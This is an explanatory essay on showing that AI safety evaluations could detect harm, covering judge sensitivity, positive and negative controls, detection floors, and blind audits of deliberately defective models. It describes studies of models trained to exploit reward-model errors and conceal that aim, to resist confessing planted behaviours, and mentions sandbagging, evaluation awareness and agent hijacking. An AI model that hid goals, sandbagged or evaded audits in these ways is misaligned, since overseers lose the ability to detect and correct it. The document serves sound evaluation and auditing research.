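# How to show that a safety evaluation could have found the problem, and how to report it when it finds none

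## What a negative safety result claims

Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations on an AI model to find out whether it will help with a crime, deceive its users, sabotage its overseers' work or cause some other harm. Many evaluations produce a negative, or null, result, meaning that the evaluators did not observe the effect they were looking for. Companies cite these results when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. A negative result is useful only if the evaluation could have detected the effect had it been there. Evaluators can check this, much as a chemist tests a reagent on a known sample before trusting it on an unknown one.

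Suppose an evaluator sends a model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and has a second model grade the replies. The grader marks none of them as harmful.

### Three ways to get a zero

A test of 520 prompts may find no harmful replies because the model never gives them, because it gives them too rarely for that many prompts to produce one, or because the instrument cannot detect them. The instrument is everything that turns the model's behaviour into a reported result: the tasks, the elicitation (the effort made to bring out the model's full capability), the scorer and the decision rule.

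An evaluation can miss a rare harm by chance. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful replies to 520 independent prompts. At a true rate of one in 100, that chance falls to 0.5%.

Blindness is harder to notice because the count alone doesn't reveal it. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 replies from Google's Gemma-3-12B to prompts designed to get past its refusals. One grader, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled none of the replies as compliant, while the reference grader found 128 compliant replies and Claude Opus 5 found 179. The Llama grader still agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the replies, since most were plain refusals, so the agreement rate alone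 would have given little cause for concern. Bin Safi had no ground-truth labels and does not treat the reference grader's labels as ground truth. But four human annotators read a sample of the replies, and their labels, weighted up to the full set, put compliance at 28.2%. That estimate is rough and comes from a small sample, but it makes the Llama grader's count of zero very hard to believe.

The grading instructions described evasive replies as ones that retreat into fiction, roleplay or general overviews without harmful detail, and many of the attacks asked for harmful instructions inside a story or a historical account. The small grader seems to have labelled such replies evasive because of their style, overlooking the harmful content, although Bin Safi has not tested this explanation by changing the grader's prompt.

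More prompts would make it less likely that the problem was missed because it is rare, but they wouldn't help if the grader can't recognize it. The same Llama grader would very probably have returned zero or close to it on 9,000 replies, and the larger sample would have made the result look better supported.

### Sensitivity, specificity and controls

A judge is a model or program that labels outputs in place of a human, as the Llama model did. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that an instrument detects. Specificity is the share of cases without the effect that it leaves unflagged. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the panel of judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe, a sensitivity of 83.6%, and flagged 37.9% of safe responses, a specificity of 62.1%. The designers accepted the false alarms to keep the misses down.

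A positive control is a case known to have the effect, which the evaluator uses to check that the evaluation can detect it. For the 520 prompts, it could be a copy of the model without its refusal training. If that copy also scores zero, the original model's zero is not evidence that it is safe. A negative control is a case known to lack the effect, such as a batch of replies that people have read and found harmless, so any reply flagged in that batch is a false alarm.

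Positive and negative controls both need to pass through the whole procedure. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with generative AI, points out that a negative control that skips the rules for selecting and splitting the data will understate how often the procedure produces a finding when there is nothing to find. Similarly, a positive control that only gives the judge a few blatantly harmful texts tests the judge, but not whether the prompts could have drawn such texts out of the model.

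### Four claims that sound alike

The sentence "we found no evidence that the model does X" can stand for at least four claims, and they need very different support.

The strongest claim is that the model cannot do X. This covers every prompt, tool and later refinement that anyone might try, so a list of failed attempts does not establish it without an argument that those attempts were good enough. Google DeepMind claimed in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests could support so strong a conclusion. Safety engineers in older fields would combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience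 and independent assessment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar point about the whole field, that the tests of the time could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

A more modest claim is that the model does X at less than a given rate. This needs a count of independent trials, a defined population, a tolerance chosen beforehand and a judge with a known miss rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, words such a claim well. The protocol includes a gate that should admit only stable signals, and in a test arm with no true signal it admitted 0 of 20 components. The paper reports a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate, rather than concluding that the gate makes no false admissions. It compares that limit with a tolerance of 20% set in advance, and restricts the conclusion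 to components of the kind sampled. The sample is small and the tolerance generous, but readers can object to either because the paper reports both.

Another possible claim is that X changes an outcome by less than a given amount, where X might be access to a model or a change in how a company runs it. This claim needs a comparison group and a margin fixed before the data come in. *SafeStart* (2026) tests a way of reducing the loss of safety when a model runs with fewer of its internal sub-networks active. It counts the method as no worse than the original model only if the data rule out a rise of 3 percentage points or more in unsafe responses. A study must also measure the outcome the claim is about. Expert ratings of a model's answers are a poor measure of what people could do with its help, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues, because the raters never try to use the answers.

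The weakest claim is that the evaluators looked for X and did not see it. An accurate account of what they did is enough to support it, but it implies nothing about what the model would do elsewhere. The claim is legitimate, but it becomes misleading when a summary or press release turns it into "the model cannot do X".

In the opening case, finding zero harmful replies fully supports the weakest claim. It also supports an upper bound of roughly 0.57% on the rate of harmful replies, at 95% confidence, if the prompts behave as independent trials and the judge misses nothing. It gives almost no support to the claim that the model cannot produce harmful replies.

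### What drug regulators call assay sensitivity

Drug regulators addressed this problem in July 2000, when the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which drafts common guidance for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, endorsed a guideline known as E10. The American text is FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The European regulator's page, EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, lists the guideline as in effect.

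Its central idea is assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from one that works less well or not at all. If a trial lacks this ability, the consequences depend on what the sponsor set out to show.

Suppose a company has a painkiller that works and wants to prove it superior to a placebo, but most of the patients leave their pills in the bottle. The two groups report the same pain, the trial fails, and the company has wasted its money. Now suppose that another company has a painkiller that does nothing and wants to show it is no worse than an established drug, by more than an agreed margin. Again the patients leave their pills in the bottle, and again the two groups report the same pain. This time the trial succeeds. The useless drug has passed as equal to the good one because neither had any effect under the conditions of the trial. (Medical writers use "blind"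 for trials in which nobody knows who got which drug, which is a virtue. The fault here is blindness in the everyday sense.)

A trial that finds a difference has shown that it could find one, but a trial that finds none usually contains no such proof. A sponsor hoping for no difference also has much less reason to follow up with patients and diagnose them properly than a sponsor hoping for a difference, since sloppiness hides the effect. However, FDA notes that errors that only add noise widen the confidence interval and make "no worse than" harder to show, so a sponsor hoping for no difference still has a motive to measure precisely.

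FDA's discussion of side effects is the passage closest to AI safety. A company may want to show that its drug does not cause some adverse event by pointing to similar rates in patients on the drug and on a placebo. FDA explains that interpreting this result requires knowing that the event would have been observed if the drug had caused it. The trial should therefore ordinarily include another treatment that does cause the event. Sometimes documented evidence that earlier trials of the same design detected such effects can replace that treatment.

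Most AI safety evaluations have the structure of the "no worse than" trial. The developer hopes for a low count or no difference, and most faults push the result that way, such as weak prompts, a tool that crashes halfway, or a judge that mistakes a story for an evasion. A developer who gets an implausibly low score on a coding benchmark will look for the bug. If the same bug occurs in a test for dangerous hacking skills, the low score is reassuring, and nobody has an urgent reason to look. Noise gives partial protection in drug trials, but it gives none here when the count is zero, because the standard upper bound then depends only on the number of trials and missed cases don't change it. There are exceptions, such as a tester whom a company pays for each confirmed jailbreak, who has an incentive to find problems.

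An agent too incapable to do damage will also score well on a test that counts only unsafe actions. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a payment screen that appears when the user only asked for a song. They recorded whether each model's next action was safe, unsafe or neither. On the 684 moments they could score automatically, AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.6%, but Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in 19.0%. In most of the remaining cases, AutoGLM tapped somewhere irrelevant or otherwise failed to do anything useful. Tang and colleagues warn that this kind of harmlessness may disappear once a model gets better at using a phone.

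### Showing presence and showing absence

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators get a lower bound on a model's capabilities when it completes a task, but learn very little when it fails. They have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of the model, and a better prompt, more training or new tools may later let it succeed.

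Their main example is dated but still useful. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a different scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as the model's upper limit would have underestimated the success rate it could reach by a factor of twenty.

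Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. When the danger is human misuse, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out the capability, and they may have advantages, such as the freedom to retrain the model, as long as nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. They see no such exception for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found, or might sandbag by performing below its real capability during the test.

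A failure proves less than a success, but it is still informative to the degree that success was expected. If a locksmith who opens nine in ten locks of a certain make fails on this one, we learn something about the lock, whereas we learn almost nothing if a passer-by fails.

Kaur gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial finds harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. After n independent trials without harm, the odds that the model is dangerous are the odds before the trials multiplied by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. The first four rows below use Kaur's illustrative rates, not measurements of any real test. The last column applies the formula to a starting probability of 50% that the model is dangerous.

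| Test, with no harm found | q₁ | q₀ | n | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, common harm | 1% | 0.5% | 520 | 7% |
| Fixed prompts, rare harm | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 44% |
| One expert campaign that separates dangerous from acceptable models | 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| One expert campaign that breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |
| Fixed prompts, judge with zero sensitivity | 0% | 0% | 520 | 50% |

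A result of zero in 520 prompts is nearly conclusive in the first row but inconclusive in the second. A single campaign can provide almost as much evidence as 520 prompts if it usually succeeds against dangerous models and usually fails against acceptable ones. The fourth row shows that a high success rate alone does not help much. With the blind judge, the test provides no evidence.

Who is right therefore depends on the claim. Barnett and Thiergart are right about "the model cannot do X", and Kaur agrees that one reproduced harmful output can settle a question that no number of clean runs can. For a claim about a rate, this asymmetry is weaker and can even reverse. In the first row, one harmful reply in 520 would be evidence that the model's harm rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five.

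All of this depends on knowing q₁, and the way to learn it is to run the test on a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often the test catches them. A good catch rate on a reference model also doesn't automatically carry over to other models. A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave in ways that the reference model did not, and the real q₁ will then be lower than the measured one.

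### What to write down before testing

Evaluators should therefore write down the event they will count, the unit, the population, the threshold of concern and the result that would count against safety before they send any prompts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on a European Commission review in which a recurring fault was that evaluations did not clearly define the property they claimed to measure.

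Counting a different event can double a rate even when the model hasn't changed. In Bin Safi's set of 900 replies, the reference grader counted 28.4% as something other than a refusal and 14.2% as actual compliance.

Problems with the unit being counted are harder to notice. Kaur points to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, and responses are what users receive. With adaptive attacks, the unit is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial.

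A negative result applies only to the population of prompts that was sampled. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), one model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. If the English rate had also been 9.3%, the chance of seeing no unsafe responses to 75 independent prompts would have been less than one in a thousand, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The English result did not hold in Swahili, for example, where the model gave some unsafe responses.

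The threshold of concern determines how large the test has to be. Kaur calculates that to keep the chance of a misleading zero below 5%, an evaluator worried about a rate of 1% needs 299 prompts, and one worried about 0.1% needs 2,995. The last entry, the result that would count against safety, is needed because once the data are in, it is easy to find reasons why two harmful replies were not really harmful.

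For the 520 prompts, the record might read as follows. The event is a reply containing usable harmful instructions, whether or not they appear inside a story. The unit is a single reply, and each prompt gets one. The population is single English requests like those in AdvBench, sent to the model as the company intends to release it. The threshold is a rate of 1%. The result counts against safety if the 95% upper bound on the rate reaches that threshold. With 520 independent prompts, this happens at two harmful replies, before any allowance for those the judge misses.

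## Designing controls that show what an evaluation can detect

Writing down in advance what will count against safety does not show that the 520-prompt evaluation would notice a harmful model. For that the evaluator needs controls, which take seven steps:

1. Choose a known positive to serve as the positive control.
2. Plant the effect at several strengths, from blatant down to none.
3. Put every planted case through the whole instrument, decision rule included.
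4. Plot the share of cases detected against their strength.
5. Read off the detection floor, the smallest planted effect that the instrument detects at a stated rate, such as 80%.
6. Run negative controls to measure the false-alarm rate.
7. Freeze the instrument, then run the real test.

The evaluator could collect harmful replies to the 520 prompts from a copy of the model without refusal training and mix them with harmless replies at rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%. To test the prompts as well, they could send all 520 to copies trained to comply with a small share of harmful requests.

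### Choosing a known positive

A natural positive is a case where the effect arose on its own, such as an older model that users have already talked into giving harmful instructions. It is realistic, but nobody knows exactly how strong the effect is, and evaluators can be wrong to assume it is there. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, checked skin-conductance recordings from 94 people for habituation, the normal weakening of a response over time. Responses weakened as expected in only 35% of them, and nobody passed both of the study's controls. The researchers withdrew the analysis and drew no conclusion from it, because the failure could have come from poor recordings or from a response that was less dependable than they had assumed.

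A planted positive has a known size. Evaluators can easily plant an effect in the data thousands of times, but only if they know what the effect would look like there. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows how far off an assumption about an effect's appearance can be. Its audit looks for signs that a model has seen a public benchmark by comparing the model's accuracy on each published question with its accuracy on two private rewrites. Opoku and Banahene deliberately contaminated four small models by training each on 100 published questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Relative to questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen.

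The audit measures only the difference, about 6 points. It therefore missed roughly three quarters of the contamination, but that estimate has a 95% interval of 50% to 113% and comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. A simulation that added 25 points to the published questions alone would have greatly overstated the audit's ability to detect contamination.

Planting an effect in a model can also fail without anyone noticing. Opoku and Banahene trained a model on 100 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, which suggested the model had learned the questions, but its accuracy on them dropped by 18 points. The training records ended in a letter ("Answer: A"), while the scorer compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option. Training had mostly taught the model to prefer whichever option came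 first.

The researchers had planted a leak that the scorer could not pick up. They caught this mistake because they had required in advance that the leak raise accuracy by at least 5 points relative to untouched questions. Without this requirement, they might have concluded that the audit had missed a contaminated model. Auditors who test their methods on deliberately misaligned models need the same kind of check.

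When they leaked the text of the correct option instead, accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the rewrites, relative to untouched questions. The rewrites had kept the answer options word for word, so the memorised answers worked just as well on them, and the audit could not detect any of this contamination.

### An easy positive on another model

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can report changes to their own internal computation. Ferrara altered the activations, the numbers passing through a network as it runs, in eight open-weight models and asked each model whether anything had changed. For comparison, the experiment included sham runs in which nothing had changed. None of the models distinguished altered runs from sham runs well enough to be useful.

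Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report changes correctly, to check that the procedure could detect correct reports. The trained model reported a change in all 100 trials with alterations not used in training, and reported no change in all 100 sham trials. With no errors in 100 trials of each kind, the 95% upper bound on each error rate is about 3%.

This result makes a broken pipeline an unlikely explanation for the null finding. But the known positive was an easy case, because the model was trained for exactly this task and tested at the layer where it had learned to do it. Its perfect score doesn't show how weak a signal the procedure could detect.

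Ferrara also points out that the control validates the instrument and does not test introspection in the other eight models. They could differ from the trained model in ways that affect the measurement. The trained model gave a readable answer in all 200 trials, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost two-thirds of its intervention trials because its reasoning ran past the length limit. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so a procedure that scored only that answer would miss that the model's stated confidence was lower after a real alteration. Comparing its confidence in one altered run and one sham would identify the altered run about 65% of the time.

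As a second check, Ferrara trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations directly, on two of the models under test. The probes identified whether an alteration was present with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75.0% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, so the activations of at least those two models contained information about the alteration to report.

An evaluation that works on one model can fail completely on another. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) reports an example from Agent Security Bench, which measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent. The benchmark's software opens each conversation with two system messages, a format that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B do not accept. In four runs, the server rejected all 400 requests and the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%. After the researchers corrected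 the software, some attacks succeeded against each agent. A known positive built on an agent that accepts the format would have passed, making the zeros look trustworthy. Evaluators should therefore build the known positive from the model under test where they can, and run it in the same configuration.

### Reading off the detection floor

Sensitivity depends on how severe the effect is. Let S(x) be the chance that the instrument detects an effect of severity x, where x might be a rate of harmful replies or the size of a difference. The sensitivity measured on a set of positives is the average of S(x) over the severities in that set, so an evaluator can raise it by choosing more blatant cases. The 80% detection floor is the smallest x at which S(x) reaches 80%, and it doesn't depend on which severities are in the set.

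In the running example, the test catches a model if the judge flags at least two of its 520 replies. If the judge flags every harmful reply and no harmless ones, the binomial formula gives a 28% chance of catching a model with a harm rate of 0.2%, a 73% chance at 0.5%, and a 97% chance at 1%. The 80% floor, the lowest harm rate that the test has at least an 80% chance of catching, is about 0.58%, which is below the 1% threshold of concern. If the judge flags only half of the harmful replies, the floor doubles to about 1.15%, which is above the threshold.

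Adding prompts would make this worse. The rule treats the rate of flagged replies as the true rate, and with such a judge a model with a 1% harm rate appears to have a rate of 0.5%. With 3,000 prompts, the upper bound would reach 1% only if at least 21 replies were flagged, and the test would catch this model only 8% of the time, down from 73% with 520 prompts. The evaluator has to correct the count for the judge's misses before applying the rule.

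Bounite and Iklassov measured detection curves for tests of whether a defence protects an agent. In the ASB benchmark, the attacker's tool appears in a list with two harmless ones, and its position affects whether the agent uses it. A random setting in Python determines the order. Changing that setting alone moved the attack success rate of one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, by up to 5 points, so a single comparison in which a defence lowers the rate by 4.5 points is weak evidence that the defence works. Their remedy was to shuffle the tools separately for each case, record the shuffle, and average over several runs with the defence and several without.

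To find out what such averages could detect, they took twelve undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B and randomly assigned four or six to each of two groups. In every run in one group, they relabelled a random set of cases as failed attacks to imitate a defence of known strength. They did this 2,000 times for each strength and counted how often each test indicated an effect.

| Test on Llama-3.1-8B | None planted | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points | 80% floor |
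|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation test, 4 runs per group | 2.1% | 10.0% | 27.6% | 65.0% | 100% | 100% | 3 to 5 points |
| Randomisation test, 6 runs per group | 4.5% | 21.2% | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 to 3 points |
| McNemar's test, 1 run per group | 0.0% | 4.8% | 12.8% | 29.5% | 69.2% | 100% | 5 to 10 points |
| Margin test, 6 runs per group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | above 10 points |

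The randomisation test reassigns the labels "defended" and "undefended" in every possible way and calculates how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. McNemar's test compares two single runs case by case. The margin test accepts an effect only if it is larger than the total share of verdicts that changed when irrelevant settings changed. This protects against an evaluator who picks a flattering setting, but it makes the test much less sensitive. The test still accepted the effect of a real defence that lowered the agent's attack success rate by 25 points.

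With four runs per group, the randomisation test would usually miss a defence with a 2-point effect and always detect one with a 5-point effect. With six runs per group, the smallest effect it can reliably detect falls below 3 points. This limit also varies between agents. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the same test with six runs per group detected a 2-point effect every time.

These floors matter because many claimed effects are small. ASB reports 39 effects of its three prompt-level defences, with a median size of 2.75 points. A comparison of single runs on Llama-3.1-8B would detect an effect of that size less than a third of the time, although ASB's results come from other models.

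All 2,000 groupings reuse the same twelve runs, so the 2.1% in the column with nothing planted is not an estimate of the test's general false-alarm rate. Bounite and Iklassov treat the detection rates as illustrations for the same reason.

It helps to put the detection floor on the same scale as the measured effect, as Truong (2026) did in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong tested whether fifteen internal measurements could match up separately trained small neural networks that would respond alike to a disturbance in training. The measurements did not clearly beat a placebo. Truong then added a known signal to them at several strengths and reran the whole analysis each time. The analysis reliably detected the signal from a strength of 0.710, on a scale where the real measurements came to 0.092. The null result is therefore evidence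 against a strong signal, and Truong claims nothing about weaker ones. It also applies only to linear signals, the kind Truong added.

### Including the decision rule

The detection rates for the planted defences assume a single comparison, but Bounite and Iklassov made six and used Holm's correction for multiple testing, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six. With four runs per group, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, or 0.17 after the correction. Even a defence that stopped every attack would therefore have failed the full rule. They increased the number of runs to six per group, which lowers the smallest possible corrected p-value to 0.013.

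Opoku and Banahene had a milder version of the same problem. Their primary interval gives a range for the model's advantage on published questions. To claim that this advantage is a sign of prior exposure, they also required a second interval to exclude zero. For the second interval, they subtracted the gap the model shows on a bank of questions that were never public, and allowed two more points for differences between the bank and the benchmark.

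They tested both in simulation, starting from the gaps they had measured in real audits. For a random share of the questions with no gap, they scored the model as correct on the published version only. They ran 4,000 simulated audits of 200 questions each at each strength.

| Planted advantage | GSM8K, primary interval | GSM8K, full claim rule | ARC, primary interval | ARC, full claim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
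| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 84% | 2% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% | 100% | 34% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% | 64% |

The full claim rule nearly always misses a ten-point advantage, even though the primary interval nearly always detects it. The private banks held only 60 and 40 questions, so the second interval extended almost 17 points to either side on average. The full rule did keep false claims to at most 0.4% of the simulated audits with nothing planted. Auditing 800 questions with a private bank of 200 would raise its detection rate for a ten-point advantage to 58% on GSM8K and 87% on ARC.

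In the real audit, none of the five models met the claim rule on either benchmark. The relevant sensitivity depends on how the evaluators word this result. For eight of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, they can use the primary interval to report that the measured gap is below about ten points. If they report only that no model met the claim rule, readers need the rule's detection rates, which show that it would often miss even a twenty-point advantage.

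### Running negative controls

A judge that flags every reply passes any positive control. Ferrara's sham runs guard against this by giving no credit to a model that always claims to notice a change. Bounite and Iklassov's results on ASB show why the check is necessary. They planted nothing and compared single runs under the benchmark's own tool order, yet McNemar's test gave a significant result in 22.3% of comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B. Evaluators who expected the nominal 5% false-positive rate would have concluded that many useless defences had an effect.

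A negative control should resemble the real case in everything except the effect. Truong's measurements overlapped heavily with ordinary quantities such as the size of a network's weights. To make placebos, Truong kept the part of the measurements that these quantities predict and shuffled the rest between networks. The real measurements appeared to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of the placebos did at least as well. In a companion analysis, placebos made from pure noise typically improved it by only about 3%. If Truong had used only those, the 16.1% improvement would have looked like a real effect.

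The private questions in Opoku and Banahene's audit also serve as a negative control, since no model can have memorised them. The control is needed because a rewrite may be slightly harder than the original even for a model that has seen neither. When they scored the science questions by the likelihood of each option, none of the gaps on the private bank was distinguishable from zero. When the models answered with a letter instead, OLMo-2-7B and SmolLM2-1.7B each scored 8.8 points higher on the "original" versions than on the rewrites, and both intervals excluded zero. A negative control therefore has to use the same scoring method as the real test.

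Some controls can't detect the problem that matters. Opoku and Banahene also calculated the gap on the private questions, treating each version in turn as the original. The average was exactly zero for every model, as it must be by arithmetic. This check can catch a bug in the code, but the average would be zero even if the originals were much easier than the rewrites.

### Enough observations at the right level

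Evaluators should run controls at the same level as the conclusion they plan to draw. Zhang and Yao analysed recordings from 75 people who had listened to simple tones. Averaged over the group, the brain's response to a tone was clear. With 30 tones per person, about as many as a laboratory session supplies, the brain response was detectable in only 53% of individuals, and a heart-rate response in 23%. A control that passes for the group is therefore weak evidence that the response can be detected in any one listener. Similarly, a judge that catches most harmful replies across six languages may miss nearly all of those in Swahili, so a claim about Swahili needs a positive control in Swahili.

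In their main individual-level analysis, Zhang and Yao tested whether the brain activity of each of 31 people tracked that person's ratings of short pieces of music. As a positive control, they checked whether each person's recordings could predict how far into the session a trial came, which should be possible because electrodes and alertness drift. The recordings did predict this for 29 of the 31 people. Of the 248 tests for a link between brain activity and ratings, 9 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

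The researchers also removed eye-movement artefacts from the recordings. This raised the number of people passing the control from 26 to 29, while the number of significant results on the real question fell from 13 to 9. The more sensitive test still did not reveal the effect, so the negative result seemed reliable.

But each person had rated only about 30 pieces. Zhang and Yao ran the same analysis on simulated data containing associations of known strength. With 30 trials per person, the analysis detected a correlation of 0.40 only 10% or 13% of the time (they give both figures). Detecting it 80% of the time would take 314 trials per person, and detecting a correlation of 0.20 that often would take 1,364. They conclude that a null result can be uninformative even when the controls pass.

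The control had passed because drift over a session was a much stronger signal than the one they were looking for. A positive control like that shows that the instrument works, but statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, also depends on the number of observations. If evaluators plant effects of realistic size at the sample size of the real test, the detection curve shows both whether the instrument works and how much power the test has. If their only positive control is an obvious effect, they need to calculate power separately.

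An evaluation's ability to detect a problem can drop abruptly as the sample shrinks. Opoku and Banahene switched to a more cautious interval for audits of fewer than 200 questions. With 200 GSM8K questions, the primary interval nearly always detected a ten-point advantage. With 100, it detected even a twenty-point advantage in only 4% of audits.

### Freezing the instrument

A detection floor applies only to the instrument it was measured with. Changing the judge prompt or the threshold can move the floor, so evaluators should finish repairing the instrument, rerun the controls and then freeze every setting before they look at the real results.

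Researchers often need to make repairs, including to the controls themselves. One of Zhang and Yao's controls looked for the brain's response to the start of a sound. It failed at first because they searched only the first 300 milliseconds, and the response peaked at 452. If they had followed the faulty criterion, they would have discarded a usable dataset. For one check, Ferrara set a pass mark that became harder to meet as the number of shuffled comparisons grew. When the check failed, Ferrara left the failure on the record and explained which comparison would have been appropriate.

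Freezing also lets evaluators confirm an effect they first noticed while exploring. In Bounite and Iklassov's early runs, repeating the user's task after every tool result seemed to make Llama-3.1-8B slightly harder to hijack. They then wrote down a new design, drew eight sets of tool orders that no earlier run had used, and ran the agent with and without this defence on each set. The attack success rate was lower with the defence on all eight sets, by 4.8 points on average (corrected p = 0.016).

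If part of the test turns out to be faulty after the freeze, evaluators can announce the change before rerunning the test and publish both results. Opoku and Banahene's length limit cut off 40.7% of one model's arithmetic answers, so they declared a longer limit, reran the audit and printed the new figures beside the registered ones. The conclusion was the same. They were less strict about the failed ARC experiment. Their stopping rule ruled out further ARC studies, but they ran another because they judged that the instrument was at fault. They disclose this and accept that some readers will discount what the extra study found.

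For the 520 prompts, the evaluator would fix the model version, prompts, sampling settings, judge and its instructions, and decision rule. An evaluator who could not build a positive control should still fix all of these and state in the report that the control is missing.

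## Testing AI audits on models with known defects

Alignment auditors look for defects such as a hidden goal or a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of work. These are harder to see than a harmful reply, which an evaluator can recognise by reading it, and the evidence may appear in only a few of several thousand conversations. As a positive control, auditors can run the audit on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known defect.

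### Blind trials with decoys

In a good trial, a red team trains the defect into a model and checks that the training worked. It also prepares benign models as decoys. A blue team then receives all the models without being told which is which, works under the limits of a real audit, and commits to a probability that each model is defective. Comparing these answers with the truth gives the share of defective models the auditors caught and the share of decoys they wrongly flagged.

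The decoys are negative controls. They need extra training too, or auditors could pick out the defective models just by noticing signs of retraining.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early trial with one defective model and no decoys. The researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

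Three of the four teams worked out what was wrong with the model, and the fastest did so with one researcher in 90 minutes. The fourth team was the only one without access to the training data, though Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. But the auditors knew from the start that the model had a defect, and after an initial period they received an example of its bad behaviour to explain. The game tested whether they could diagnose a defect, and gives little evidence of whether they would have picked this model out from healthy ones. The successful teams also relied on finding a small part of the training data that explained the whole defect, but auditors of a real model can't expect such a part to exist.

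Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic built AI agents that can repeat an audit from the same starting point. One agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The 95% interval for its detection rate is roughly 35% to 93%, so it might miss most defects of this kind or very few. It also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read.

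### The same defect, planted in different ways

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an auditing agent on a much larger set of 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety, and made four models for each behaviour. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then split each half between two methods of training a model not to confess.

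The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could name ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the more effective training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from how the trainers had planted them. An auditor who had tested the agent only on the easiest group would have expected more than twice its actual success rate on the hardest.

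Results also varied by behaviour. One behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An agent limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered it. Given a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

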